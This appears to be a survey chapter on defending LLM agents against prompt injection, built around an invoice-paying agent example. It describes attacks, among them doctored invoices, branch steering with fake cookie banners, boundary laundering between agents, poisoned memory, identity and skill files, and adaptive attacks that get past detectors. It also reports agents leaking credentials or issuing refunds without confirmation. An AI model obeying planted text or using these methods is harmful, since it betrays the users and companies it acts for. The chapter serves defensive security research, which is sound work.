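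*IH-Challenge* (2026) applied reinforcement learning, which rewards successful responses, to GPT-5-Mini. The model became more robust to attacks it had not seen in training, including one that inserts a fake system message. Its score on a test for over-refusal rose from 0.79 to 1.00, so in this case the added robustness did not make it refuse more harmless requests. The other unseen attacks came from a fixed set written by people and from an attack model that did not adapt to its target. The results therefore do not show whether the trained model would withstand someone who kept adjusting an attack until it worked.

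*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) uses models' written reasoning to distinguish three kinds of failure. If the invoice agent had wrongly released the disputed payment, its reasoning might have left out the clerk's order to hold it, or mentioned both instructions but ranked them wrongly. The agent might also have concluded correctly that the clerk's order prevailed, then made the transfer anyway. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would miss this third kind of failure.

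### Separate internal representations

A model normally represents a token by the same list of numbers, called an embedding, whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the architecture so that the embeddings differ. It splits the embedding of every data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). Instruction tokens keep their original embeddings. The word "pay" therefore has a different embedding when it appears on an invoice than when the clerk types it.

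The rotation adds no parameters, but the model has to learn what it means, so the team fine-tuned models on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples that contained no attacks. ASIDE raised the separation score by 12 to 44 percentage points over models that received the same training but used ordinary delimiters. The score measures whether a model acts on a probe only when the probe is in the instructions. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of text injections, but only from 45% to 36% on a harder set. The rotation shows the model where each token came from but does not force it to act on that information.

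Later comparisons are mixed. *Heads of Security* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, adapted ASIDE to models that reason before answering. One version had an attack success rate of 8.7%, but ASIDE made the models worse at calling tools, which is a serious drawback for an agent. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) reports that an earlier method, which adds a learned signal to each embedding, protects Qwen3 from direct injection better than ASIDE does. It also warns that these defences start from different base models, so the fairest comparison is how much each one improves on its own base model.

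A supplier can't undo the rotation by typing delimiters into an invoice, because the surrounding software marks which tokens are data, but that software can still label text wrongly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to rank its inputs gives more influence to any text with a privileged label, whether or not the label is correct. If the invoice agent saves a false statement from an invoice as a note, and the runtime later loads that note into the system prompt, the note may have more influence on a model with a stronger hierarchy. An attacker who plants a trusted contact in a stored file exploits the same weakness.

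### Why a learned ranking gives no guarantee

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that training alone can't secure an agent. Their argument applies to the invoice agent as follows.

1. The agent's security depends on the model ranking its inputs correctly. In security terms, the model is part of the trusted computing base, the components that have to work for the system to be secure.
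2. Training makes a correct ranking probable, but nobody can prove that the model will produce one for every input.
3. There are some inputs for which the ranking fails.
4. The attacker chooses the input and can search for those exceptions.
5. An attacker who searches for long enough will therefore find an input that works.

Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate this with a guard that correctly denies access 99% of the time, leaving an attacker to exploit the other 1%. They also stress that a model may respond differently to the same prompt, but the argument doesn't depend on this randomness. A model that always gave the same response to the same input could still have exceptions nobody had found, and an attacker who found one could use it every time.

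The evidence that these models have exploitable exceptions comes from experience, since the lack of a proof that there are none does not show that they exist. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that attackers repeatedly got past model-based defences in computer vision, and it conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade model-based defences that separate instructions from data. The defences above fit this pattern. StruQ stopped nearly all handwritten attacks but not attacks found by an automated search. SecAlign stopped most attacks from that search, but *May I have your Attention?* (2025) then described attacks designed around the model's architecture that break defences of this type. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attacks adapted to each defence got past most of the published defences it tested. This evidence does not rule out a future model without exploitable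 exceptions, but a company has no good reason to assume that its current model has none.

The attacker's search also has practical limits. Some of the strongest attacks need access to the model's internal values, which Chen and colleagues, in the SecAlign study, think real attackers typically lack. A supplier who sends one invoice a week learns little from each failure and may attract attention. But the supplier can rehearse on another copy of the same model, or on a similar one, and send only the invoice that worked. CAISI's tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggest that the rehearsal setup would not have to match the company's system exactly.

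For the same reason, a developer's published injection rate means little unless the developer also states how many attempts were allowed and which safeguards were active. A low rate may reflect a single attempt per attack, or a separate filter that a company would not have if it used the model on its own. Syed and colleagues warn against directly comparing results from defences that act at different layers.

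### What a lower success rate is worth

Christodorescu and colleagues consider hardening a model through training valuable but rarely sufficient, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise accepts that a robust model reduces the burden on other defences. When fewer attacks succeed, the attacker has to work harder to find one that does, and each failed invoice gives someone another chance to notice the attack. Hardening may also stop careless attackers altogether, including those who paste familiar phrases into web pages.

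Combining defences can lower the risk much further. Suppose the model follows the instructions in 2% of doctored invoices, and a separate check misses 5% of the resulting transfers. If the failures are independent, 0.1% of the doctored invoices lead to a wrongful payment. The failures are more likely to be independent if the check compares the account number with the supplier register than if a second language model reads the same invoice, because wording that works on one model may also work on the other.

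Pant and colleagues expect a mature defence to need several such layers. They estimate that engineers took about three decades to develop a mature defence against buffer overflows, whereas researchers identified prompt injection only around 2022.

The company can also avoid relying on the model's ranking alone for its security. If the clerk records the supplier as disputed in the payment software, the software can block the transfer, whichever instruction the model follows. It can also compare the invoice with the purchase order and reject a payment of 4,200 euros for goods ordered at 2,400. The software can't test whether a supplier's warnings are sincere, so in a week when money is short, the model or the clerk must still judge which supplier to pay first.

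## Keeping untrusted text away from the component that plans

A model trained to rank its instructions still reads every invoice and can still make transfers. Architectural separation gives these two jobs to different components. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. At a minimum, the component that reads invoices can't have a tool that moves money or sends files out of the company. Its output must also be harmless. For example, its reply must not contain a link that would send supplier records to an outsider's server when the clerk clicks it.

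Keeping untrusted text away from the planner doesn't require any model to recognise an attack. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore looks for proofs that cover every behaviour of a worst-case language model. If a design is safe even when the model reading untrusted text obeys every instruction in it, more persuasive instructions can't make the design unsafe.

### The dual-model pattern

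Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed an early design of this kind. A privileged model takes requests from the user and has access to tools. A quarantined model processes untrusted text and has no tools. The controller between them is ordinary software.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email and names a variable to hold it. The controller fetches the email and stores its text in that variable. The privileged model then requests a summary of the variable's contents, so the controller inserts the text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer in a second variable. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display the second variable. Throughout, the privileged model handles only the variable names and never receives the text of the email or the summary.

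Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, such as "invoice", "reminder" and "other", the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on, because these category names cannot contain an injected instruction.

He calls his own solution "pretty bad" because it is harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. The pattern also treats whatever the user types as trusted. If the clerk pastes a supplier's email into the Friday request, the privileged model processes the email as part of the request.

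### CaMeL's planner, reader and interpreter

The dual-model pattern protects an agent's control flow, meaning which actions it takes and in what order. It does less to protect the data flow, meaning the values passed into those actions, because a variable may hold something false. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, addresses both. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's three parts. A planner sees only the trusted request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A reader, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores each value with a provenance label, which the rules governing tool calls can check.

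For the clerk's request to pay the week's approved invoices, the planner might write a program like this:

```
for invoice in approved_invoices(this_week):
    details = reader("Find the account number and amount", invoice)
    transfer(details.account, details.amount)
```

The run then goes as follows.

1. The planner receives the clerk's request, the company's rules and descriptions of the tools. It writes the program before any component has opened an invoice.
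2. The interpreter calls the tool that lists approved invoices. Suppose there are three.
3. The interpreter gives the text of the first invoice to the reader, along with the question in the program. The reader has to answer in a fixed form with one field for the account number and one for the amount.
4. The interpreter stores the answer and calls the transfer tool with those two values.
5. The interpreter repeats steps 3 and 4 for the other two invoices and stops.

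The planner has to write code for data it hasn't seen, so it needs to know the format of each tool's output in advance, whereas an ordinary agent can work out the format by looking at the output. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add full descriptions of these formats to their test environments before CaMeL agents performed reasonably well.

Suppose the second invoice contains an instruction to send a further 4,000 euros to another account. The reader may treat the instruction as genuine, but it can't call the transfer tool, its answer has only two fields, and the program makes one transfer per invoice. The planner could add a transfer to the program, but it never reads the invoice, so the agent still makes only three payments.

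The second invoice can still misdirect its own payment. If the planted text gets the reader to return the attacker's account number, the interpreter will pass that number to the transfer tool. A false number printed on the invoice would have the same effect.

A better program would reduce the problem by getting only the supplier's name from the reader and taking the account number from the supplier register. The invoice would then still influence which registered supplier gets the money, and how much, but it couldn't introduce a new account. The company's rule against paying unregistered accounts has a similar effect if the payment software enforces it, but neither measure catches an inflated amount.

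Whether an invoice can add a payment also depends on where the program gets its list of invoices. If the program looped over every invoice in the mailbox instead of only the approved ones, an attacker could add a payment by sending another invoice. That payment would not violate control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill and colleagues define as execution that stays within a plan determined by trusted information alone. Under this definition, untrusted data may affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, or how often it repeats a loop, but can't introduce an action that the planner did not write.

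CaMeL's software also has weaknesses, and Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a critique that found two. The interpreter can leave a value labelled as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it. When a program fails and the planner tries again, the pattern of failures over repeated attempts can leak information. These are faults in the implementation more than in the design, but they would still affect a company that runs the software.

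### Six patterns and the tasks they rule out

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to apply the principle. Each gains security by making some tasks impossible.

| Pattern | What it forbids | Tasks it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Returning the result of an action to the model | Anything that requires the agent to read a result, such as finding the amount on an invoice |
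| Plan then execute | Letting tool output change the list of actions | Tasks whose next step depends on what a document contains |
| Map-reduce | Giving tools to the models that read documents, or letting one document affect the reading of another | Comparing documents during reading, or passing unrestricted text from them to the model that acts |
| Dual model | Showing untrusted text to the model that has the tools | Tasks in which that model has to understand the text to choose an action |
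| Code then execute | Departing from a program written in advance | Tasks with steps the planner can't foresee |
| Context minimisation | Keeping the user's request in the context while the model writes its reply | Conversations in which the reply depends on the user's exact words |

CaMeL is an example of the code-then-execute pattern. Unlike the other patterns, context minimisation guards against the user. For instance, a customer might try to talk a sales chatbot into a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database query, and the software then deletes the request, so the model doesn't see the persuasive wording when it writes its offer.

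Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that searches a set of files for this month's invoices and emails the information to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could have achieved the same result by sending a real one.

The patterns protect different things, so a developer may need more than one. An agent with a fixed plan to email today's calendar to the user's boss will send only that email, but an attacker who plants text in the calendar can change what it says. Map-reduce would prevent this only if the software restricted what the calendar reader could return, and the boss might then get just a list of times.

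Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and they present the restrictions as necessary for having any. The restrictions barely limit the usefulness of the invoice agent, whose work hardly changes from week to week, but they would be much more limiting for an assistant that has to handle everything that arrives in someone's inbox.

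### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |

In one team's tests, CaMeL stopped every attack but halved the number of completed tasks. To save computing time, the team let the planner try each program three times instead of the default ten. They put the original CaMeL paper's figure at about 35%, so the extra attempts would have recovered only a small part of the loss.

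The zero is expected from this design because the attacker's goals in AgentDojo usually require an action that would not appear in a plan made without the attacker's influence. The result therefore provides little evidence about attacks that replace a value in a planned action, such as the account number in a payment the clerk requested.

The size of the drop in utility is harder to explain. The percentages correspond to 60 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks completed without a defence and 30 with CaMeL. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of the 97 require the agent to change its plan after seeing the data. Even if CaMeL failed all six, that would leave a drop of 24 tasks to explain. Most likely, the planner could have foreseen the right steps for these tasks, but its programs failed because it had to write them without seeing an example of the emails and files they would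 process.

If so, better planners should lose less, and some evidence suggests they do. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by a smaller but still noticeable 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

### Privilege separation in OpenClaw

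A simpler design splits an agent into two parts and does not need a planner that writes programs. Cheng and Tsao built one in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026). One part, the reader, opens incoming email and can only save a summary. The other, the actor, can send email but receives only the summary. The summary can also be a structured message with fields for the sender, subject, main content and any action items.

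Cheng and Tsao, of the security company Trend Micro, took their attacks from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which contestants tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. They started with 22,899 distinct texts that had succeeded in the challenge and ran them against a single OpenClaw agent with GPT-5-mini. Only 649 (2.8%) worked, and the team then tested these on the other configurations.

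| Configuration | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 | 100% |
| Single agent with structured messages | 92 | 14.18% |
| Separate reader and actor | 2 | 0.31% |
| Separate reader and actor with structured messages | 0 | 0% |

The 100% results from how Cheng and Tsao chose the attacks. Because a model's output varies between runs, some of the 649 would probably have failed in a second run against the same undefended agent. The paper reports no such run, so it is impossible to say how much of the drop from 649 to 92 came from structured messages rather than chance. The comparison between 92 and 2 is sounder, because both configurations faced the same attacks and the gap is large. The difference between two successes and none is too small to show that structured messages add anything to isolation.

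The selection also excludes any attack that fails against a single agent but works against a pair. Cheng and Tsao calculate that isolation alone would let through 0.009% of all 22,899 texts, which holds only if none of the 22,250 texts they left out is such an attack.

The attacks were a fixed set, all written to beat other systems. An attacker who knew about the two agents would write text meant to survive the summary and then influence the actor. This might work, since material from the injection appeared in 63.7% of the summaries in the full design. A program scanned the summaries for suspicious patterns, but it only recorded what it found without blocking anything. The actor therefore read text that an attacker had partly shaped, which Willison's pattern forbids. The reader cannot send email because it has no tool for it, but how the actor responds to a manipulated summary depends on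 the model.

Cheng and Tsao did not report utility, so the test leaves open whether the two agents could still do an email assistant's job.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

The main objection to planning first is that many tasks reveal their steps only as the agent works. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define the distinction precisely. Let D be the possible states of the data, and let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete the task when the data are in state d. The task is data independent if

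⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d in D

Some tasks can be completed with the same sequence of actions whatever the data contain. An agent can forward the three newest emails to a colleague this way, because it can pass their contents along in a variable. No fixed sequence works for a request to complete today's items on a to-do list, because the items determine which tools the agent needs.

Strictly speaking, paying the week's approved invoices also depends on the data, since the number of transfers varies, but CaMeL can do it because a program can contain loops and branches. Tasks are harder when the planner can't anticipate the branches. If the clerk asks the agent to deal with this week's supplier emails, one supplier may want a copy of a receipt, another may dispute a deduction, and a third may ask for something the company has never done before.

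*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent told to run a program's tests and fix the ones that fail. The general plan is easy to write, but the right changes depend on the error messages. An agent that can't revise its plan may repeat the same failing call and never finish.

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 attack cases and 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. The tasks average 7.1 steps, and each requires the agent to adjust its plan as it goes and to follow at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. Li and colleagues tested ten defences and found almost all of them either insecure or too restrictive. Utility fell severely for CaMeL and two other defences that rely on an initial plan. It was close to zero for two filters that scan for planted instructions, because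 they couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones.

The results show that CaMeL does badly on tasks that require a change of plan, but not how common such tasks are in practice. They make up about 6% of AgentDojo's tasks and, by design, all of AgentDyn's. A company would have to look at its own agent's work to see which benchmark it resembles more. The invoice agent's work is probably closer to AgentDojo, which includes bill payments.

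### Planning one step at a time

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft respond to the objection with FIDES, a system that calls the planner again after every action. The planner sees the results of trusted tools. If a result is less trustworthy or more confidential than what the planner has read so far, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

The planner can then query an isolated model about the variable and specify the form of the answer, such as yes or no. For example, when the invoice agent processes supplier emails, the planner can have the isolated model check whether an email requests a copy of a receipt. If the answer is yes, the planner looks up the payment and sends the copy to the supplier's registered address. It chooses these steps based on the answer, without reading the email.

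The attacker regains some limited influence over the agent's actions, because a malicious email can cause a false yes. If the planner always responds to the same answers in the same way, an attacker who controls k yes-or-no answers can select among at most 2ᵏ courses of action. Three answers allow at most eight, and the planner has chosen the actions in each. Free text would give the attacker far more influence. FIDES therefore records the type of each answer, so a company's rules can allow a payment based on a yes or no but not one based on a paragraph.

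The company can also no longer inspect a complete program before the agent starts. FIDES blocks confidential data from flowing directly into an outgoing message, but someone who can observe the sequence of tool calls may still infer confidential information from it. For example, an outsider who saw the agent contact a manager before paying could infer that the invoice exceeded 5,000 euros. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter standard, called noninterference, that would prevent this, but rejected it because the agent could then hardly call any tool with outside effects after reading confidential data.

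With suitable rules in force, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Without the rules, some attacks succeeded, so hiding text in variables did not protect the agent by itself. One likely reason is that the planner can also request a variable's full contents. When enabled, the rules limit what it can do next.

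### Plans for a screen the planner can't see

Computer-use agents operate ordinary software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to these agents, although they seem a poor fit for advance planning because they normally look at the screen before every click. The planner writes one large program that provides for many possible screens. At each point, a vision model describes the current screen, an isolated model checks a prediction about it, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

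The programs average 213 lines and about 40 branches, and around half of each consists of fallbacks that a given run never uses. By comparison, CaMeL's programs in AgentDojo average 52 lines and about 4 branches.

Foerster and colleagues say that their design retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. That figure comes from 109 tasks in a set based on what an ordinary agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do. It counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, and the success rate on a single attempt was 28.4%. The 57% figure is relevant if someone can pick out the successful attempt before it takes effect, but an invoice agent can't make five attempts at a payment and keep the best one.

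The team also tried planning one step at a time in the style of FIDES. This solved 33.3% of 60 tasks at the first attempt, compared with 41.7% for the single large program. It used nearly 30 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while the large program used less than twice as many. Planning in advance may therefore use fewer tokens even for tasks that change as the agent works, if the planner can guess what might happen.

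The branches provide the flexibility but also create the main weakness, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. Nearly every browsing plan includes a step to close such banners, so the vision model reports where the fake one is. The agent then follows its plan exactly by clicking it, which opens the attacker's website. The researchers tested two safeguards, one that compares the screenshot with the page's underlying code and one that asks a second model, but versions of their attacks got past both.

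Control-flow integrity gives less protection here than it does for the invoice agent because a click has no fixed meaning. If a plan contains one transfer per invoice, the company knows roughly what the agent can do, but a click at whatever position the vision model returns could close a banner, delete a file or confirm a purchase. This also makes it difficult to write rules that allow some clicks and refuse others.

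### Short hints between two agents

Twin Agent, by Hu and colleagues, lets some free text reach the agent that acts, but keeps it short. An Explore Agent reads everything, including untrusted text, but leaves all actions to a Safe Agent, which doesn't see the untrusted text. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint of at most 100 characters, or 200 on the AgentDojo benchmark. A detector blocks hints that look like injections.

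This restores most of an ordinary agent's freedom, because the Safe Agent can change its plan when a hint justifies it. The team tested the design with GPT-5.2 agents on 232 bug-fixing tasks, hiding attacks in the bug reports that instructed the agent to write or delete a file.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Two agents with no communication | 0.0% | 0.0% |
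| Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |

On AgentDojo, Twin Agent completed 62.9% of tasks and 0.1% of attacks succeeded, so it avoided almost all of CaMeL's loss of utility. On 60 finance and customer-management tasks from another benchmark, it reduced the attack success rate to 3.3%, from 10.0% with GPT-5.2 and 26.7% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The bug-fixing version costs about twice as much to run as an ordinary agent.

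Planted text can reach the planner in Twin Agent, whereas CaMeL's structure prevents this. Twin Agent's safety depends on the assumption that nobody can write an injection that is short enough to fit, looks harmless enough to pass the detector and is persuasive enough to work on the Safe Agent. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no formal guarantee.

Hu and colleagues also tested the assumption with an adaptive attack. An automated search produced malicious hints, and a second injection got the Explore Agent to copy them word for word every time. Malicious hints got past the detector at least once in 57 of the 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 (4.7% of all tasks). When they ran those 11 tasks five more times, none of the attacks succeeded. They conclude that the successes were random but still count them as security failures.

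The bug-fixing tests also cover only attacks planted in the bug report. The Safe Agent couldn't read the report, but it could read the project's files and the output of every command, so an instruction planted in a README would have reached it directly.

For the invoice agent, the length limit would do little to stop false data, because an account number fits easily into 100 characters. A hint that a supplier has changed its bank details also contains nothing that a detector of planted instructions should flag.

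### Isolation across several agents

Companies increasingly divide work among specialised agents, one of which delegates tasks to the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed in October 2026 that such a system can be insecure even if every agent in it runs CaMeL.

In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a co-worker a Slack message summarising job applicants. The coordinator asks a database agent for the applicants' details, has its own reader summarise them, and asks a notification agent to send the summary. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address. Neither the coordinator's planner nor the database agent's planner reads this instruction. But the coordinator puts the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treats the message as a request from its user. The notification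 agent's planner therefore reads the planted instruction as trusted text and adds an email to its program. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They argue that it is possible in any such hierarchy with at least two agents and one untrusted tool, assuming the agents are flexible enough to pass one tool's results to another.

The same could happen if the company had one agent read invoices and another make payments. An instruction on an invoice would be data for the reading agent but could reach the paying agent as part of its orders.

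Their extension, multi-CaMeL, splits communication between agents into one channel for the instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and another for values, which the planner can refer to by name but not see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on the output of a tool, so the coordinator can tell the notification agent to send the attached summary to Julie, but it can't write the summary into the instruction.

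The team divided the tools in AgentDojo among several agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against separate CaMeL agents involved boundary laundering. Without any defence, the success rate varied widely between models; it was 36.1% on GPT-4.1 and zero on GPT-5.5. The test therefore cannot measure multi-CaMeL's benefit for GPT-5.5, and the researchers caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might well succeed against that model. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL's average task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of separate CaMeL agents.

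Multi-CaMeL lets a company use specialised agents, each of which plans its own part of the work, without giving up control-flow integrity. But it uses more programs than a single agent would, and untrusted data can still affect which branch each program follows. The guarantee also depends on the interpreter tracking every dependency correctly. This matters more than in a single agent, because a value wrongly labelled as trusted can enter an instruction that another planner reads. So far, the design covers only hierarchies in which each agent takes instructions from a single parent.

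It doesn't answer the objection about tasks that nobody can plan in advance. Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined occurred because an agent had committed to a program before seeing the data. In several cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested equipment or period, so it returned data for something similar, which the coordinator's program used without checking. If an agent returned September's approved invoices when asked for October's, the invoice agent could pay September's suppliers twice, even without an attacker.

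## Protecting stored instructions, memory and settings from change

CaMeL and similar designs keep the text of an invoice away from the planner during a session. But many agents save notes, edit their own instruction files and install skills, and the runtime loads these when the next session starts. If an attacker gets text into one of those files, the next planner reads it as trusted background, and isolation within that session no longer helps.

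### Insertion and activation

An attack on persistent state has two phases. In the insertion phase, the attacker gets false or harmful material into something the agent stores. In the activation phase, a later session loads that material and the agent acts on it, usually after an ordinary request from someone who knows nothing about the attack.

Suppose the clerk asks the invoice agent in March to sort the mailbox. An email from an attacker claims that a supplier has changed bank and that the finance department has confirmed the new account. The agent saves this as a note. In April the supplier sends a genuine invoice, and the clerk asks the agent to pay it. The agent finds the note, concludes that the supplier register is out of date, and sends the money to the attacker. The attack works only if the rule about registered accounts exists only as text or the agent can update the register itself.

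The agent recorded a fact in March and paid an approved invoice in April, so neither session looks suspicious on its own. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) treats memory poisoning as two violations. Writing the entry violates data isolation, and acting on it later violates source authorisation, because the agent treats its own record as if it came from an authenticated source.

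A malicious instruction can still work long after an agent reads it. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tested agents that read one malicious email and then worked through up to 100 harmless sessions before the user raised a sensitive topic such as tax or health. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent leaked the user's data at a high rate both immediately after the email and after 100 sessions. Tests of this kind are recent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions.

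Genuine memories can make memory poisoning less likely to succeed. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, attacked a hospital records assistant by getting it to store a false link between two patients' numbers. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when the memory started empty and 6.67% of the time when it already held six genuine entries. The assistant retrieved only the three entries worded most like the new question, so genuine entries crowded out the false one. The test was small, with only one pair of patients, and the result is less reassuring for agents such as OpenClaw, which load their whole memory file at the start of every session.

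### The OpenClaw study

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested both phases on a working OpenClaw agent, with persistent state divided into capability, identity and knowledge. The agent had access to a live Gmail account, the payment service Stripe in test mode, and the files on a Mac Mini. Six of the 12 scenarios leak private data, such as a passport scan or login credentials. The other six cause damage that is hard to undo, such as refunding all recent charges or deleting the agent's own workspace.

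The team tested each of four models on 88 cases: 12 without poisoning, 24 with poisoned knowledge, 26 with poisoned identity files and 26 with poisoned skills. They averaged the results over five runs. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without first asking for confirmation.

| What was poisoned | Average | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
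|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.6% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Knowledge | 74.4% | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Identity | 64.3% | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Skills | 68.3% | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the agent's architecture and not in any particular model. Every model got much worse under attack, but the choice of model still made a large difference. Poisoning the agent's knowledge worked half as often on Opus 4.6 as on Sonnet 4.5.

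Poisoned knowledge gives the agent a false account of past events. In one case, the attacker got the agent to record a made-up habit of issuing refunds. When a later message asked for the usual refunds, the agent issued them in bulk without checking. Without the false record, it treated a batch of refunds as a serious step and asked for confirmation.

In half of the knowledge cases, the false fact appeared earlier in the same conversation instead of in the memory file. Opus 4.6 acted on 40.0% of the false facts from the conversation and 80.0% of those in its memory file. Being part of the agent's own record apparently made a claim more convincing to this model. GPT-5.4 acted on both at nearly the same rate, 83.3% for the conversation and 85.0% for the memory file.

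Poisoned identity files change whom the agent trusts. In one case, the attacker added an address to the owner's profile as a backup location. When asked in a later message to copy its configuration to the backup, the agent uploaded login credentials to that address. It still classified the credentials as sensitive but treated the destination as authorised. Stripe's log would expose a false refund history, but this kind of lie is harder to check because no outside record shows where an owner prefers to keep backups.

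The success rates for skills, such as 55.4% on Opus 4.6, combine two kinds of attack. Some skills had harmful instructions in their documentation, which the model reads. These worked 75.0% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 but only 3.3% on Opus 4.6. Others had harmless documentation and a harmful command hidden in a program. These worked every time on both models, because an agent can run a skill's program without the model reading it. One such skill looked up an internet address as advertised while deleting the agent's workspace in the background. On GPT-5.4, the hidden commands worked 77.1% of the time, because the model sometimes read the program first and refused to run it.

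The agents accepted between 87.5% and 100% of the knowledge insertions and between 65.4% and 96.2% of the identity insertions, but an outside attacker would probably find insertion harder than in these tests. The team sent its prompts through Telegram, a channel the agent's owner uses, and a supplier's email should carry less authority. In the skill cases, the user had already installed the malicious skill.

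*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns against confusing an activation rate with the success rate of a whole attack. The two are related by

P(harm) = P(stored) × P(harm | stored)

If the invoice agent saved 10% of the attacker's false notes about bank details and later acted on 80% of those, 8% of the attacker's emails would lead to a wrongful payment.

### Three defences made of text

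Wang and colleagues then added three defences to the agent running Sonnet 4.5, the model on which poisoning had worked most often. The first added facts about risk to the memory file, for example that refunds are irreversible. The second added rules to the instruction file, such as a rule to confirm before acting on outside systems. The third was a security skill with a checklist for use before any consequential action.

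| Added defence | No poisoning | Knowledge | Identity | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Facts about risk | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Safety rules | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Checklist | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

The checklist did best, probably because the agent applies it at the moment of acting. One item requires the agent to trace the action to a clear instruction from the owner, not just to a stored note or habit. But the checklist can't help when the harm is inside a program the model doesn't read. Programs account for 14 of the 26 skill cases, so a checklist that stopped every attack using written instructions but none using programs would leave an attack success rate of 54%, not far below the measured 63.8%.

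The checklist also worked well only when the team loaded it at the start of each session. When it was just installed, the agent didn't open it on its own, and attacks through knowledge succeeded 71.7% of the time and attacks through identity 76.2%. One item warns about soft wording such as "the usual", which the request in the refund attack used, but an attacker who had read the checklist could choose other words. The study doesn't test such an adaptive attack or measure how often the checklist would interrupt legitimate work.

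### What the file-protection test measured

In a final experiment, Wang and colleagues tried to protect the memory and identity files. The average rate of malicious writes fell from 87.0% to 5.0%, but the rate of legitimate updates, such as recording a refund policy or a contact's details, also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. The researchers call this a tradeoff between evolution and safety, and conclude that the protection effectively freezes the agent's ability to learn.

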